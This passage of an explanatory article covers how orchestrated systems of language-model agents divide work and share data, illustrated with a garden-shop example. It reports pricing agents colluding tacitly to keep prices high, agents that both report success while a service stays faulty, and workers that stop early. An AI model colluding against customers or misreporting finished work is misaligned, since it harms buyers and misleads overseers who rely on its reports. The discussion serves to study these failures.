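# Orchestrating many AI agents in shared environments, and how their coordination fails

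## What is an orchestrated system of AI agents?

An orchestrated system of AI agents is a group of programs that work on connected tasks at the same time, with a way to divide the work and combine the results. Each program uses a large language model, which is software trained on text to produce text, to choose its next step. Computer scientists have studied how to coordinate many programs for decades. Language models changed the field because one general-purpose model can write code, bargain with a supplier and answer a complaint, and because an operator can start another copy in moments.

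An online shop for garden tools might run four agents around the clock. One buys stock from suppliers, one sets prices, and one answers customers. The fourth turns the owner's weekly instructions into tasks for the other three.

### The parts of the system

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To act, for example by ordering a spade, it needs a harness, which is software that turns the model's text into actions and feeds the outcomes back to it as new text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop, in which the agent plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. A program that sends one question to a model and prints the answer has no such loop, and the study does not count it as an agent.

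In the shop, the harness gives the model its pricing instructions and a record of what the agent has done so far. The model returns a command to look up a rival's price for a steel spade. The harness fetches the rival's page and adds the price, £34, to the record. On the next turn, the model returns a command to list the shop's own spade at £33. The harness carries out the command or, if the owner has set an approval checkpoint there, holds it until a person agrees. Here, as in Reid and colleagues' work, words such as "plan" and "goal" describe a pattern in the output and its effects, without implying human-like understanding or intent.

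The fourth agent is the orchestrator. It splits a goal, such as clearing the winter stock by March, into tasks, assigns them and combines the results. An ordinary program with fixed rules can fill the same role. A worker is an agent that carries out a task from the orchestrator, and a handoff occurs when one agent passes a task, message or result to another. The shared environment is whatever several agents can read and change, here the stock ledger, the price list, the company's bank account and the suppliers' order pages. Several workers can share one design. In the spring rush, the shop might start fifty copies of its customer agent from one specification, and each copy would be a separate agent with its own record of its conversations.

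### A formal description

Researchers at Google and MIT have put these parts into symbols. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write an agent system as $S = (A, E, C, \Omega)$, where

- $A$ is the set of agents, here the buyer, the pricing agent, the customer agent and the orchestrator;
- $E$ is the shared environment, from the stock ledger to the suppliers' order pages;
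- $C$ is the communication structure, or topology, which fixes who can send messages to whom (in the shop, each worker exchanges messages only with the orchestrator);
- $\Omega$ is the orchestration policy, the rules for running the group.

The policy determines how the system combines the workers' results, whether the orchestrator may override a worker, whether memory carries over between rounds, and when the system stops. Suppose the pricing agent proposes 40% off hedge trimmers the same morning that the buyer reports a shortage of them. The communication structure gets both messages to the orchestrator, but the policy determines whether the orchestrator can veto the discount. A survey of the field, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), also distinguishes orchestration from routing, which means choosing which agent receives a given task or message. Sending a complaint about a bent rake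 to the customer agent is routing, while a standing rule that every refund above £100 goes back to the orchestrator is part of the orchestration.

Each agent has a reasoning policy (usually the language model), a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a decision function $\pi_i$ that maps its history to its next action. At step $t$, agent $i$ with history $h_{i,t}$ does the following:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}), \qquad o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad h_{i,t+1} = h_{i,t} \oplus (\alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t})$$

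The agent chooses an action $\alpha$, the environment returns an observation $o$, and the harness appends both to the history. When the history grows longer than the model can take in, the harness shortens it.

Kim and colleagues compare four basic communication structures:

- Independent: the agents work separately and send their results to a collecting step, which joins them without comparing them.
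- Centralised: each worker exchanges messages with one orchestrator and with no other agent.
- Decentralised: no agent is in charge, and every agent exchanges messages with every other over several rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator assigns the work, and workers can also message one another.

The best structure depends on the task. The structures also differ in how many channels they need. Ten agents have 9 channels in a centralised system and 45 in a decentralised one. *Agents that Matter* (2026), a study that borrows the four structures, gives its hybrid a channel between every pair of workers. With the orchestrator's own channels, ten agents again have 45, so the diagram is identical to that of the decentralised system. The two systems differ in their policy, since in the hybrid one agent hands out the work.

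Agents labelled "independent" don't exchange messages, but they can still affect one another. Reid and colleagues count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including reading and writing the same files. If the shop's buyer and pricing agent never exchange a message but both work from the stock ledger, each still changes what the other does.

### When the agents never stop

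The shop's agents cannot start afresh with each task, as a chatbot can with each question, because the ledger still contains what they did yesterday. If the buyer enters a wrong delivery date on Monday, the customer agent will be quoting it on Thursday. By then the harness may have cut Monday's steps from the buyer's history, leaving the date in the ledger without the reasons for it.

The environment also changes between an agent's observations. At ten o'clock the pricing agent reads that the shop has 200 spades. Five seconds later the customer agent reserves 180 of them for a landscaping firm. The pricing agent, still working from 200, then cuts the price to clear a surplus that no longer exists. Each agent acted sensibly on what it had read. The formula above omits this problem because it makes the observation depend only on the agent's own action. A fuller version would be $o_{i,t} = E(s_t,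 \alpha_{i,t})$, where $s_t$ is the state of the environment after everyone's earlier actions, including those of customers and rival shops.

Agents can also take too many steps for a person to review. Four agents that each act once every ten seconds take 34,560 actions a day. A person who spent half a minute on each would get through 960 in an eight-hour shift, less than 3% of the total. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through such a system faster than anyone can intervene, and that oversight designed for the pace of human staff is overwhelmed. They would rely more on guardrails that work without human review. In the shop, one such guardrail could be a minimum price that the harness enforces whatever the model returns.

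### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A common way to sort the failures of such systems starts from the agents' incentives. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into three kinds, based on whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same goals.

Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Agents have the same goal only if they rank all outcomes identically, as teammates do when they win a prize together or not at all. Two agents that each want the prize for themselves have different goals. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on an American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left. Together, the trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,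 compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters created the conflict on purpose, so the results are little guide to how often it would happen in practice, but they do show that two agents can each follow a sound rule and together block an emergency vehicle. In the garden shop, the buyer stocks up on rakes for a spring promotion, but the pricing agent mistakes them for overstock and sells them off in February.

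Conflict is a failure to cooperate by agents whose goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome in which at least one party could have done better without making another worse off. This includes wars, lawsuits and the overuse of common resources. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity for pollution, the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapse only 54% of the time. An everyday example would be a shopping assistant that reserves the last lawnmower at each of five shops so that its user can decide later. If enough assistants did this, every shop would show "sold out" while the mowers were still in the warehouse.

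Agents may share a goal or pursue separate ones. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case of each. The planner, executor and reviewer in a coding system all work toward one result, whereas a profit-seeking agent in a market pursues its own objective even against the interests of the market. An owner can also give its own agents conflicting goals without noticing. If the shop's pricing agent is instructed to protect margins and its customer agent is instructed to raise satisfaction scores, a dispute between them over refunds is a conflict of goals, even though both belong to the same company.

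Collusion is cooperation that harms others. Hammond and colleagues note that the term has no universal definition, but it usually implies secrecy. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they do not. Hammond and colleagues' main example is the German petrol market, where many stations began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Margins over the wholesale price rose by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. The software was much simpler than a language-model agent, and collusion is only inferred from the margins, though Hammond and colleagues consider the evidence strong. In the shop's case, its pricing agent and a rival's might each find that the other immediately matches every price cut, so both keep charging £45 for a spade that would sell for £33 if they competed.

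Whether better models will help also depends on the agents' incentives. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. They don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, where the agents' goals work against the outcome people want and more capable agents may pursue those goals more effectively.

### Failures that can arise under any incentives

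Some failures do not depend on the agents' goals. Hammond and colleagues treat the spread of errors and similarity between agents as risk factors, and describe such factors as "largely independent" of incentives.

An experiment on how errors spread had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each round whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, even though nothing in the set-up rewarded distortion.

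Suppose a supplier's page lists a £40 hedge trimmer at £4 by mistake. The shop's buyer, pricing agent and customer agent share a goal, and they respectively record the cost, list the trimmer at £6 and confirm the orders. A rival's pricing agent, whose goal is to beat the shop, matches the £6 price, so the mistake spreads to a company with opposed interests. If the supplier's page had instead listed the trimmer at £400, and the two pricing agents had already settled into following each other's increases, the typing error would have led to customers paying a cartel price. A similar upward spiral happened in 2011, when two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, which is unlikely to have helped either seller.

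Similar agents can fail together without communicating. If they share a model, prompt or data source, one flaw in it can lead them all to make the same mistake, which is called a common-cause failure. Miscoordination occurs when two copies of the shop's buyer both notice that twine is low and both order it. Conflict occurs when buyers at a hundred shops read the same frost warning and compete for one supplier's plant covers, each ordering more than it needs in case the others order first. Pricing agents that run on the same model could also arrive at the same high price without exchanging messages. Hammond and colleagues note that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, so banning messages between sellers' agents would not rule out collusion.

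### How widely companies use them

In surveys from 2026, many companies reported using agents, but few gave them much freedom. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report on the survey, 80% of the responding firms had deployed agents and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. Only about 100 firms completed the whole questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

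Outside finance the figures are rougher. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The US Census Bureau asks only about AI in general, so its figures are an upper limit on agent use among the firms it surveys. Its October release, charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), shows that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees had used AI in some business function in the previous two weeks. Even allowing for the difference in company size, that is hard to reconcile with 40% scaling agents, and McKinsey's respondents are probably keener on AI than most.

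None of these surveys counts orchestrated systems separately, and a firm with one agent answering emails can report that it uses agents. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, found that companies had many agents but rarely connected them by design. Customer-facing systems typically passed a query once, from a router to a specialist, and often only one agent was active at a time. Agents belonging to different employees interacted by accident, through shared documents and calendars. The exception was software development, where commercial coding agents already start other agents and give them parts of a task to do in parallel.

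## How does an orchestrator divide and assign work?

Suppose the owner of the garden shop wants a new supplier of hedge trimmers and has a list of six candidates. The shop's orchestrator could handle the request in eight steps:

1. Split the goal. Each supplier gets its own search, and a comparison follows at the end.
2. Record which tasks depend on which. The comparison needs all six searches, but no search needs another, so the searches can run at the same time.
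3. Choose a worker and a model for each task. A small, cheap model can copy prices out of a catalogue, while the comparison may need a stronger one.
4. Write each worker's instructions.
5. Set a budget and a stopping rule, such as 15 tool calls per supplier.
6. Check the results. A second agent might open the catalogue page and confirm the price.
7. Combine the results into one table, with any gaps marked.
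8. Replan if necessary. If two of the suppliers turn out to be resellers for the same factory, the orchestrator can drop one and look for a seventh candidate.

Real systems often merge or skip steps, and some leave a few of them to a person or to an ordinary program.

### Choosing workers and limiting their effort

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, describe the choice of worker mathematically. At step $k$ the orchestrator has a context $C_{k-1}$, which holds the user's request and everything the workers have returned so far. It gives each of the $n$ workers a probability of being the right one to act next:

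$$p_i(k) = P(e_k = e_i \mid C_{k-1}), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(k) = 1$$

The orchestrator then selects a worker and adds that worker's output to the context. The entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the workers, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures how uncertain the choice is. With seven workers, entropy ranges from 0, when one worker has probability 1, to about 2.8 bits, when all seven are equally likely.

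In their theory, progress on the task narrows the choice, while the growing pile of old outputs widens it again:

$$\bar{H}(t) = A e^{-\gamma t}\sin(\omega t + \phi) + \beta \ln(t+1) + H_0$$

The first term is an oscillation that dies away as the task nears completion. The second grows with the length of the history, and $H_0$ is the model's baseline uncertainty. A curve with six adjustable parameters can fit many kinds of data, and the test runs lasted at most 20 steps, so a good fit only weakly supports the theory. Their count of failures is more useful. Across four kinds of system (research, coding, web browsing and document retrieval), they traced most failures to the orchestrator and 32.4% to the workers. Models that reason at length did well on single tasks but often failed as orchestrators, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to a crowded context.

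Orchestrators also misjudge how much work a question needs. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built a research system whose early versions started 50 workers for simple queries. According to *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the company's engineers then wrote limits into the orchestrator's instructions. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison gets 2 to 4 workers with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research gets more than 10 workers.

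Deciding when to stop is harder when nobody knows in advance how much there is to find. One rule in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the manual for a newer tool, is to search in rounds and stop after two rounds that turn up nothing new. The rule works only if later rounds search new places. If six workers looking for suppliers all search the same trade directory, they will soon stop finding new ones, even if many suppliers aren't listed there.

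A worker is a poor judge of its own output. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three known weaknesses of Claude: it prefers its own findings, stops early (after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, for example), and loses track of the goal as the harness shortens the history. A separate agent with its own context can check each result against a list of criteria. This costs extra, and according to the article, most ordinary coding tasks don't need five reviewers.

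### What a good task description contains

A worker starts with an empty history, so it has the owner's request and the other workers' tasks only if the orchestrator passes them on. Anthropic at first let its orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that every worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

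In the shop, "look into hedge trimmer suppliers" would invite the same trouble. A better instruction for one of the six workers would be:

> Find this supplier's trade price for a 60 cm battery hedge trimmer in lots of 50, the delivery time to Leeds, and the warranty length. Use the supplier's own catalogue and terms, not resellers' pages. Other workers are covering the other five suppliers. For each of the three values, return the value and the page it came from, or "not found". Stop after 15 tool calls.

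The worker has no other way to learn that the shop is in Leeds. The sentence about the other workers keeps it from pricing the whole market. The "not found" option matters too, because Anthropic's early agents searched endlessly for nonexistent sources.

A strict output format also helps the orchestrator combine results. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) points out that older theories of coordination assume messages of a known form, whereas language-model agents exchange ordinary sentences that only approximately match what the receiver expects. The meaning can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. Anthropic's newer tool can partly restore a known form by letting the script require a worker to return named fields. The harness rejects an answer that lacks them, and after five failed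 attempts the call ends with an error. The check covers only the form of the answer, so a trimmer priced at £4 instead of £40 would pass.

### The longest chain sets the limit

Suppose planning the supplier comparison takes 5 minutes, each of the six searches takes 10, and the final synthesis takes 5. One agent doing everything in turn needs $5 + 6 \times 10 + 5 = 70$ minutes. Six workers can run the searches at the same time, which cuts the total to $5 + 10 + 5 = 20$ minutes. The job is 3.5 times faster rather than six times faster because planning and synthesis take as long as before. A seventh worker would have nothing to do because there are only six searches.

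Suppose one supplier has a slow website and its search takes 40 minutes. The whole job then takes the six workers 50 minutes, and five of them are idle for half an hour.

| | One agent | Three workers | Six workers |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Every search takes 10 minutes | 70 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| One search takes 40 minutes | 100 minutes | 50 or 60 minutes | 50 minutes |

In the second case, three workers can finish as quickly as six if the slow search starts first. If the search waits for the second round, they need 60 minutes. An orchestrator that can guess which task will take longest should therefore assign it first.

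The general rule uses two quantities. Let $W$ be the total working time of all tasks and $L$ the length of the longest chain of tasks in which each must wait for the one before, known as the critical path. With $p$ equally fast workers, the finishing time satisfies

$$T_p \geq \max\left(L, \frac{W}{p}\right)$$

Adding workers reduces $W/p$ but not $L$. In the first case $L$ is 20 minutes (planning, one search, synthesis), and in the second it is 50. To go faster, the orchestrator has to shorten the chain, for instance by giving half of the slow supplier's catalogue to a second worker. It can also set a deadline and write the comparison without the results that miss it. The example leaves out handoff time, so real gains are smaller.

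Delays become more likely as the group grows. If each search independently has a 10% chance of stalling, the chance that at least one stalls is 47% with six workers and 88% with twenty. In Anthropic's tool, if a worker goes silent, the harness restarts it up to five times. The restarted worker gets the original instructions but no record of the failed attempt, although any files changed in that attempt stay changed. If the restarts run out and the task was part of a parallel batch, the run can continue with an empty result for that task.

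### Patterns of organisation

The simplest pattern is a fixed pipeline, in which every item passes through the same stages in the same order. For a customer complaint, one agent could classify the message, a second look up the order, a third draft a reply and a fourth check it against the refund policy. Each complaint still takes as long as its four stages combined, but the first agent can start on the next complaint while the second is still working. Pipelines suit repetitive work but handle unexpected cases badly. A complaint that contains a legal threat will go through the usual four stages unless someone planned for it.

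An orchestrator with workers suits a job that splits into separate pieces that nobody could list in advance. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes how OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used agents this way in October 2026 to analyse data from millions of brain cells. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), nearly 2,000 agents analysed cell responses, searched the literature and merged their findings into one map of genes and possible mechanisms in 32 minutes. PerturbAI estimated that people doing the analysis in sequence would need months to a year, but nobody ran that comparison. The map's suggestions still need laboratory tests.

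An orchestrator can also give every worker the same task. In what Anthropic calls a tournament, several agents each try a different approach, and a judging agent compares their attempts in pairs until one is left. This suits matters of taste, such as choosing a product name, where a model can compare two options more reliably than it can score each one.

Recursive planners handle goals too large for one orchestrator to split up. A top-level planner divides the goal into areas, and a planner in each area divides it again. Cursor, which makes a programming editor, organizes its planners and workers this way. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allows delegation up to five levels deep, according to the software company Inventive HQ. If every agent delegated to five others, the fifth level would hold 3,125 agents. Each extra level also adds a handoff where a detail such as "delivery to Leeds"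 can be lost. Some products don't allow recursion. *Claude Managed Agents X* (Hightower, 2026) describes an Anthropic service in which one coordinator delegates to a fixed roster of specialists, only one level deep.

The last non-bidding pattern is self-selection, in which peers choose their own tasks from a shared list. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov trace the idea to Linda, a 1985 system in which programs left items in a common space for others to pick up, without knowing one another's names. Self-selection suits many small, interchangeable tasks of unpredictable length, because any worker that finishes early takes the next one. It suits large tasks less well, because no agent is responsible for the parts that nobody picks. Claude Code's "agent teams" are a compromise, with a lead agent, a shared task list and a handful of long-running peers. Anthropic still labels them experimental and leaves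 them off by default.

### Bidding and the contract net protocol

Bidding is older than most of these systems. In 1980 the computer scientist Reid Smith published the contract net protocol, a set of messages by which networked computers could share out work. A computer with a task to give away is the manager, and one that takes it on is the contractor. The main messages come in this order:

1. The manager broadcasts a task announcement, which contains a short description of the task, the conditions for eligibility, the information a bid must include, and a deadline for bids.
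2. Eligible computers compare the announcements they have received and send a bid on the task that suits them best.
3. The manager compares the bids and sends an award, with the full specification of the task, to the winner.
4. The contractor works on the task and may send interim reports.
5. The contractor sends a final report with the result. The manager can also end the contract early with a termination message.

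Contractors choose which tasks to bid on, and managers choose among the bids. A contractor may also split its task and announce the pieces, becoming a manager itself. Smith also allowed a manager that already knows the right contractor to skip the announcement and bidding and offer the task directly, which the contractor can accept or refuse.

Most orchestrators of language models now use something close to this shortcut. They still have a manager and a contractor, though under other names, and they keep the full task specification, the final report, the power to terminate and sometimes subcontracting. They have mostly dropped the announcement and the bids, probably because copies of one model have the same abilities and would submit nearly identical bids, and because starting a new copy is easier than finding a free one. When the models differ, the orchestrator can judge for itself which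 one suits the task. In one pattern from Anthropic's guide, an agent first checks how large and complicated a piece of code is, then sends the task to a cheaper or a stronger model.

Bidding still makes sense when workers have information the manager lacks. If the shop's agent announces an order for 50 hedge trimmers to six suppliers' agents, each bid reflects that supplier's stock and costs. But because the suppliers are separately owned, they also have reasons to bid dishonestly, unlike Smith's cooperating computers.

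### Anthropic's research system and its successor

Anthropic's 2025 system is one of the best-documented examples of an orchestrator with workers. A lead agent received the user's question and first saved its plan to an external memory, because the harness cut off its context at 200,000 tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average slightly shorter than a word). It then started three to five workers at once. Each worker searched the web, judged the results, refined its next query and returned a summary. In Anthropic's own tests, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the workers on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

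The lead agent combined the summaries and decided whether it had enough information. If not, it changed its strategy or started more workers. When the loop ended, a separate citation agent went through the report and the documents to match each claim with its source. Running the workers in parallel and having each make several tool calls at once cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. But multi-agent runs used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

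Its main weakness, as in the 40-minute example, was that the lead agent waited for every worker in a batch before it went on, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. While it waited, it couldn't redirect a worker that had gone the wrong way, and the workers couldn't warn each other. Anthropic also found that information got lost when everything passed through the lead agent. It recommended that workers save long results, such as code or reports, to files and send back only a reference.

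In Claude Code, Anthropic has since moved this kind of work to another design, launched in May 2026. *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes how Claude writes a script for the task, and the script runs tens to hundreds of worker agents. To audit a website's code for missing login checks, for example, a short script asks one agent to list the files, starts an agent for each file, and collects the answers. The script keeps the intermediate results in variables, so only the final answer enters the context of the model that wrote the script. If Zhu and colleagues are right about crowded contexts, this removes one of the main causes of failure.

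A ready-made script has replaced the 2025 research loop. It searches several angles of a question, fetches the sources, checks them against one another, has agents vote on each claim and drops the claims that fail. If the agents can't check a claim, because of a network error for instance, the final report lists it as unverified instead of refuted. Anthropic limits a run to 16 agents at a time, unless the user raises that limit, and to 1,000 in total, mainly to stop runaway loops. The default advice to Claude is to use fewer than ten agents.

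### Fixed plans and replanning

A script written before the run is a fixed plan, though it can contain loops and conditions. A person can read it, approve it and run it again. It also can't silently skip item 36 of 50. But it can only handle events its author foresaw. In Anthropic's tool, the user can't give new directions mid-run, and according to the manual, a job that needs someone's approval at each stage should be split into separate workflows.

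Changing a plan halfway can also waste finished work. If a script starts agents A, B, C and D in that order and B fails, a relaunch reuses A's result but runs C and D again, even if both had finished. The harness reruns them because it can't determine whether they depended on B.

The lead agent of 2025 replanned after every batch. That suits research, where the first results often change the question, but each pause adds time, and the agent keeps the plan in a context that grows with every round. In the supplier example, suppose a five-minute check would reveal that four of the six suppliers don't accept new customers. Running this check before assigning the searches lengthens the longest chain, so the job takes 25 minutes instead of 20, but the agents work for a total of 35 minutes instead of 70. Replanning is worthwhile when early results are likely to cancel or redirect a lot of later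 work, and when computing time matters more to the owner than the delay.

### Orchestrators trained to delegate

Anthropic's engineers put rules for delegation into their orchestrator's instructions, while Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained its model to delegate. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Its technical report on Kimi K2.5, a model from January 2026, describes an "agent swarm" in which the orchestrator decides how many workers to create, up to 100, and what to assign them.

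Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the workers' model fixed. When a team gets an answer right, it is hard to know which worker deserves the credit, and a worker may have done its part well in a run that failed. With fixed workers, the reward falls on the decisions to delegate. In simplified form it has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

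The term $r_{\text{perf}}$ rewards a good final result. The term $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards starting workers, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything itself. On its own, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ would also reward starting useless workers, so $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards assigned tasks that the workers complete. During training, Moonshot gradually reduced $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, leaving only $r_{\text{perf}}$.

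It also limited the length of the longest chain instead of the total amount of work. If stage $t$ takes the orchestrator $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ steps and its $i$-th worker $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ steps, then

$$\text{critical steps} = \sum_{t}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right)$$

If each step took one minute, the supplier comparison would take 20 critical steps with six workers and 70 with one agent. Adding workers lowers the count only when it shortens the longest task in a stage. Moonshot reported runs up to 4.5 times faster than with a single agent. But the measure counts steps rather than time, so a worker that waits ten minutes for a slow web page uses only one step. An orchestrator trained with a fixed set of workers may delegate less well to workers with different strengths.

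### OpenAI's 10,000 agents

In September 2026 OpenAI used far more agents on a single problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The agents solved it by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce unlimited speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the effort, though mostly at the level of groups of agents.

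OpenAI assigned groups of agents to all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Agents could send messages only within their own group. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and settled a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then took agents off the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler result and put them to work on Navier–Stokes. It also switched them to a newer version of the model during the run.

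After the groups had explored different approaches for a while, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on in new prompts. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the researcher Dan Roberts compared the researchers' role to that of "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups". So people, with help from Codex, did much of the orchestrator's work between groups, splitting up the problem, moving agents around and changing the plan. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and to verify it.

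In the work on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. That is roughly 48,000 tokens per message, the length of a short book, so most of the text was the agents' own work rather than messages. Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs, so at most about 5% of pairs can have exchanged even one individually addressed message. The agents must have communicated in smaller groups, sent messages to many recipients, or both.

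All the problems together used about 300 billion tokens, which Willison priced at $15 million at OpenAI's public rates for GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million at the same rate. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported OpenAI's own figure as "millions of dollars".

OpenAI did not disclose how the group of 10,000 agents was organized. It may have had one lead agent, several layers of planners, or peers that chose their own tasks. OpenAI also did not explain who divided the proof into parts, how agents checked one another's partial results, or how the group decided to abandon an approach. The run is therefore not evidence for any particular pattern above, and another laboratory could not rebuild the group from the published description.

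## How do many agents share files, data and tools?

Suppose the garden shop has 10 wheelbarrows, and two copies of its customer agent are each dealing with a buyer who wants 8:

1. Agent A reads the stock ledger, which lists 10.
2. Agent B reads the ledger and also gets 10.
3. Agent A sells 8 and writes the remainder, 2, into the ledger.
4. Agent B sells 8 and writes the remainder, 2, into the ledger.

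The shop has now promised 16 wheelbarrows and owns 10, while the ledger lists 2 as available. Both agents subtracted correctly.

Agent B acted on a stale read, a value that was correct when the agent read it but had changed by the time the agent used it. B's ledger entry was also a conflicting write, in which two agents change the same item and at least one doesn't account for the other's change. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a test in which four agents wrote to one shared entry without protection. Agents silently overwrote one another's work in all 20 trials. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced the same kind of loss in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance.

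An ordinary database can solve the wheelbarrow problem with one command that subtracts 8 only if at least 8 remain. That works because the decision depends on a single number, but an agent's decision may depend on a dozen files and take several minutes.

Stale reads can also cause damage when no two agents write to the same place. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live cluster of computers. Agent A had to repair three services running a faulty version of their software. Agent B had to set up a trial copy of one of those services. B read the faulty version number and built its copy from it two seconds before A made the repairs. A had listed the services to fix before the copy existed, so it missed the copy. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy stayed on the faulty version.

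Database engineers would call this result non-serialisable, because the agents could not have produced it by working one after the other. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had gone first, A would have found and fixed the copy.

### Locks and leases

The oldest remedy is a lock. An agent gets the lock on an item, reads the item, decides what to do, writes the change and releases the lock. Any other agent that wants the item waits until then. In the shop, B would wait until A had written 2, then read 2 and turn down the second order.

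A database typically holds a lock for milliseconds, but an agent may hold one for minutes while its model generates text. Agents also tend to read far more than they change, so they lock far more than they need. Two agents can block each other permanently, for example if A has locked the ledger and needs the price list while B has locked the price list and needs the ledger. To break this deadlock, the harness has to stop one agent and undo its work. Lyu and colleagues tested locks on ten pairs of tasks and counted 0.81 deadlocks per trial. With locks, two agents working at once finished only 1.04 times as fast as two working in turn. In Khan's tests, locking also raised token use, up to 1.6 times the normal amount with GPT-4o and 2.3 times with Claude.

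If an agent crashes while holding a lock, the others may wait forever. A lease avoids this by expiring after a set time. But the time limit has to be longer than the slowest task, and it is hard to predict how long a language model will take. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) used a default of 30 seconds. On slow cloud machines, the lease sometimes ran out while the model was still generating, and the system discarded a valid change. A longer lease would prevent that, but the other agents would have to wait longer after every crash.

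### Checking for changes before writing

Optimistic concurrency control lets agents work without waiting for each other and checks for conflicts when they write. Each item has a version number. Suppose both shop agents read version 41 of the ledger. A writes first, so the ledger accepts the change and moves to version 42. The ledger then rejects B's write because it is based on the old version, and B has to read again and reconsider. The rejection only helps if it comes before B has promised the wheelbarrows to a customer, so the agent should update the ledger before confirming the sale.

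The main overhead is rejected work. When Lyu and colleagues made an agent restart its whole task after a conflict, pairs of agents took longer than they would have working one after the other, and used 1.83 times as many tokens. In Khan's tests, a rejection wasted only one round of generation, and token use rose by about 8% on one workload and by too little to detect on the others.

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that also limits repeated work. STORM rejects an agent's write if any file the agent has read has since changed. The agent keeps its history and receives the current file with a list of the changes. It also gets a short reservation on the file, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

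They tested STORM by having agents rewrite 16 Python libraries from scratch to pass the original tests. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a STORM team passed an average of 82.5% of each library's tests, compared with 66.4% for a single agent and 63.8% for a team whose members worked on separate copies. STORM also beat separate copies with Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With those two models, a single agent had a slightly higher average than the STORM team, but the team passed more tests in total because it did better on the large libraries.

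### Separate copies, merged later

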